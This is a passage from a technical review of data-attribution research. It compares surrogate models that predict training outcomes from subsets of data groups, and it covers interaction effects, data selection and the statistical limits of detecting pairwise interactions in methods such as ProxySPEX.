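Interaction terms gave smaller gains when a pretrained model was fine-tuned. Heidari and colleagues taught Qwen2-7B facts that linked five sports with five kinds of music. They made a group of four documents for each sport and each kind of music, ten groups in all, and fine-tuned the model on 88 different subsets.

| Surrogate | Share of variance explained (R²) |
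|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 |
| Linear plus the five sport–music pairs | 0.556 |
| Quadratic | 0.565 |
| Sum of products | 0.668 |
| Average of several sums of products | 0.734 |

Adding pairwise interaction terms to the linear surrogate didn't help, even for the pairs that ought to matter. The sum of products did better, but its R² had a standard deviation of 0.084 across choices of subsets for fitting and testing. Its fit also depends on its random starting values because, unlike linear or kernel regression, it has no single solution that can be calculated directly. Picking the best of eight fits gave a lower average R² (0.616) than using a single fit. Averaging fits worked best, which suggests that much of the error came from instability.

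Results were mixed on AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with adapters on all 256 subsets of eight groups, using six adapter sizes and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. They then tested how well surrogates fitted to 128 subsets recovered each group's average effect at α = 0.5. The relative error was 0.163 for a tensor train, 0.170 for a linear surrogate and 0.201 for a quadratic one. Across all the subset counts they tried, polynomial and kernel surrogates did better than tensor networks. A linear surrogate is a strong baseline in this test because its weights estimate the average effects directly.

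A simpler AG News experiment shows how grouping can create interactions. Heidari and colleagues split each class of articles into two or three groups and refitted a word-count classifier on subsets of the ten groups. With 512 subsets, the linear surrogate's normalised error was 0.479, compared with 0.034 for a kernel and 0.014 for a sum of products. But at α = 0.5, about 57% of random subsets lack an entire class, which would almost never happen with a random half of the individual articles. Much of the interaction probably comes from losing a whole class, so the experiment provides little evidence about interactions between single articles.

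Interactions can also change during training. When a model was trained on chains of arithmetic, with the data split into eight groups, interactions accounted for up to 66% of the variation between subsets midway through training but only 22% at the end. Two groups with the same kind of long problem were complementary while the model was learning to solve such problems and redundant afterwards. The model probably needed both groups to learn the skill quickly, but either was enough given more time.

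These experiments make strong interactions plausible wherever several sources contain the same fact or a task requires facts from different sources. The addition task has both features by design, with three perfect copies of each lesson and no other way to learn it. Ordinary text contains partial copies and indirect evidence, as in the experiment on tracing facts in mT5, so its interactions should be weaker and harder to describe with a few product terms.

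### Better predictions and better data selection

A surrogate that predicts outputs more accurately doesn't always choose better training data. Heidari and colleagues tested this on a version of the addition task with 12 groups, two for each of the three additions. They used each surrogate to rank sets of four groups by predicted output, then checked whether its three highest-ranked sets taught all three additions. The share of sets that did was 63% for the linear surrogate, 95% for the quadratic, 98% for the tensor train, and 100% for the cubic and kernel surrogates, compared with 12% for sets chosen at random.

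Including interactions clearly helped here, but the most detailed surrogate had no further advantage. The tensor train identified complementary triples of groups far better than the cubic surrogate, with an average precision of 0.76 compared with 0.32. But to choose well, a surrogate only needs to rank a good set first, even if it predicts many other sets badly.

On the 24-group task, Heidari and colleagues retrained the model on each surrogate's top choice of three groups for ten chains of additions. When fitted on 1,024 retrainings, the linear surrogate and the tensor train each chose a complete set for eight of the ten chains, while the cubic, kernel and sum-of-products surrogates did so for all ten. The tensor train had also succeeded on all ten with half as many retrainings, so the extra data made its choices worse while improving its predictions. That comparison used a single seed.

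Converting a surrogate back into one score per group can lose most of what it learned about interactions. On an eight-group version of the task, the kernel surrogate's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual outputs. When Heidari and colleagues reduced it to one score per group and added up the scores, the correlation fell to 0.39, little better than the linear surrogate's 0.34. The LDS, which tests such sums, would therefore not capture most of the kernel surrogate's advantage.

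Zhang and colleagues did use one score per item for selection, the average prediction over subsets containing that item. When they chose four examples for a language model's prompt, the kernel surrogate gave a lower loss than the linear one on movie reviews (0.16 versus 0.20) and on coin-flip puzzles (0.02 versus 0.05). When they chose robot tasks to train together, rewards rose from 13.1 to 18.8, but the standard deviations were 4.3 and 5.6. Using the multimodal kernel of Zhang and colleagues to choose which fifth of the examples kept their images raised average test accuracy over the best existing method by 1.5 percentage points on the accident data and 2.3 on the standard tasks.

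The pair term in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* still gives the clearest gain in selecting individual training examples, and it improved the selections for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The term comes from gradients and curvature, so it requires no retraining and avoids the counting problem.

### Searching among single examples

*ProxySPEX* looks for interactions between single training images. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and that they form a hierarchy, so that if three images interact strongly, the pairs and single images within that group usually matter too. The method has three main steps:

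1. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the inclusion vectors and model outputs. These are many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree that checks for image A and then for image B can represent an interaction between them.
2. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which takes an exact calculation and no further retraining.
3. Keep the largest coefficients, and refit their values by regression if this improves the predictions.

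The evidence for a hierarchy comes from a different problem, explaining how words and image patches in a model's input affect its output. In a simulation where interactions involved five units and none of their smaller subsets mattered, the trees performed poorly. The method should work better on redundant training images, since each usually has some effect alone.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers reused Ilyas and colleagues' 300,000 networks and analysed 60 test images. The images in the strongest redundant pairs mostly resembled both each other and the test image. Complementary images from different classes may together mark the boundary between those classes.

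The labels "redundant" and "complementary" come from the signs of the interaction terms and are sometimes wrong. For one test image of a frog, the top complementary pair was two bird images that were actually redundant. Strong interactions with other images had changed the sign of the pair's term. *ProxySPEX* doesn't report whether the interactions improved predictions on CIFAR-10 compared with a linear fit, and it doesn't test the pairs by retraining without them, so their effects are plausible but unconfirmed.

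A rough calculation shows why confirming them matters. At α = 0.5, a pool of 300,000 networks has about 75,000 for each of the four ways to include or exclude two images. Comparing the four averages estimates the pair's interaction with a standard error of about 0.7% of the margin's standard deviation. Among 1.25 billion pairs with no interaction, the largest estimate would reach about six standard errors by chance, or 4.5% of the margin's standard deviation. If the seed noise is near the median that Vary and colleagues measured, this is about ten times a single image's typical effect. Interactions between near-duplicates might exceed that threshold, but most weaker ones would not.

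Searching fewer pairs helps only a little. A set of 1,000 chosen images has about 500,000 pairs, and the largest estimate due to chance is still nearly five standard errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many networks, or 1.2 million.

Another experiment had too few observations to measure most pairs. Heidari and colleagues used 500 single examples as demonstrations in a language model's prompts, so the model itself never changed. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, which form six pairs, so 800 prompts can include at most 4,800 of the 124,750 possible pairs. Interaction surrogates still reduced prediction error by about 10% on coin-flip puzzles and by 3% to 7% on arithmetic problems. With so few pairs observed, the improvement probably came from general patterns in how demonstrations combine, or from better regularisation, rather than from knowledge of particular pairs.
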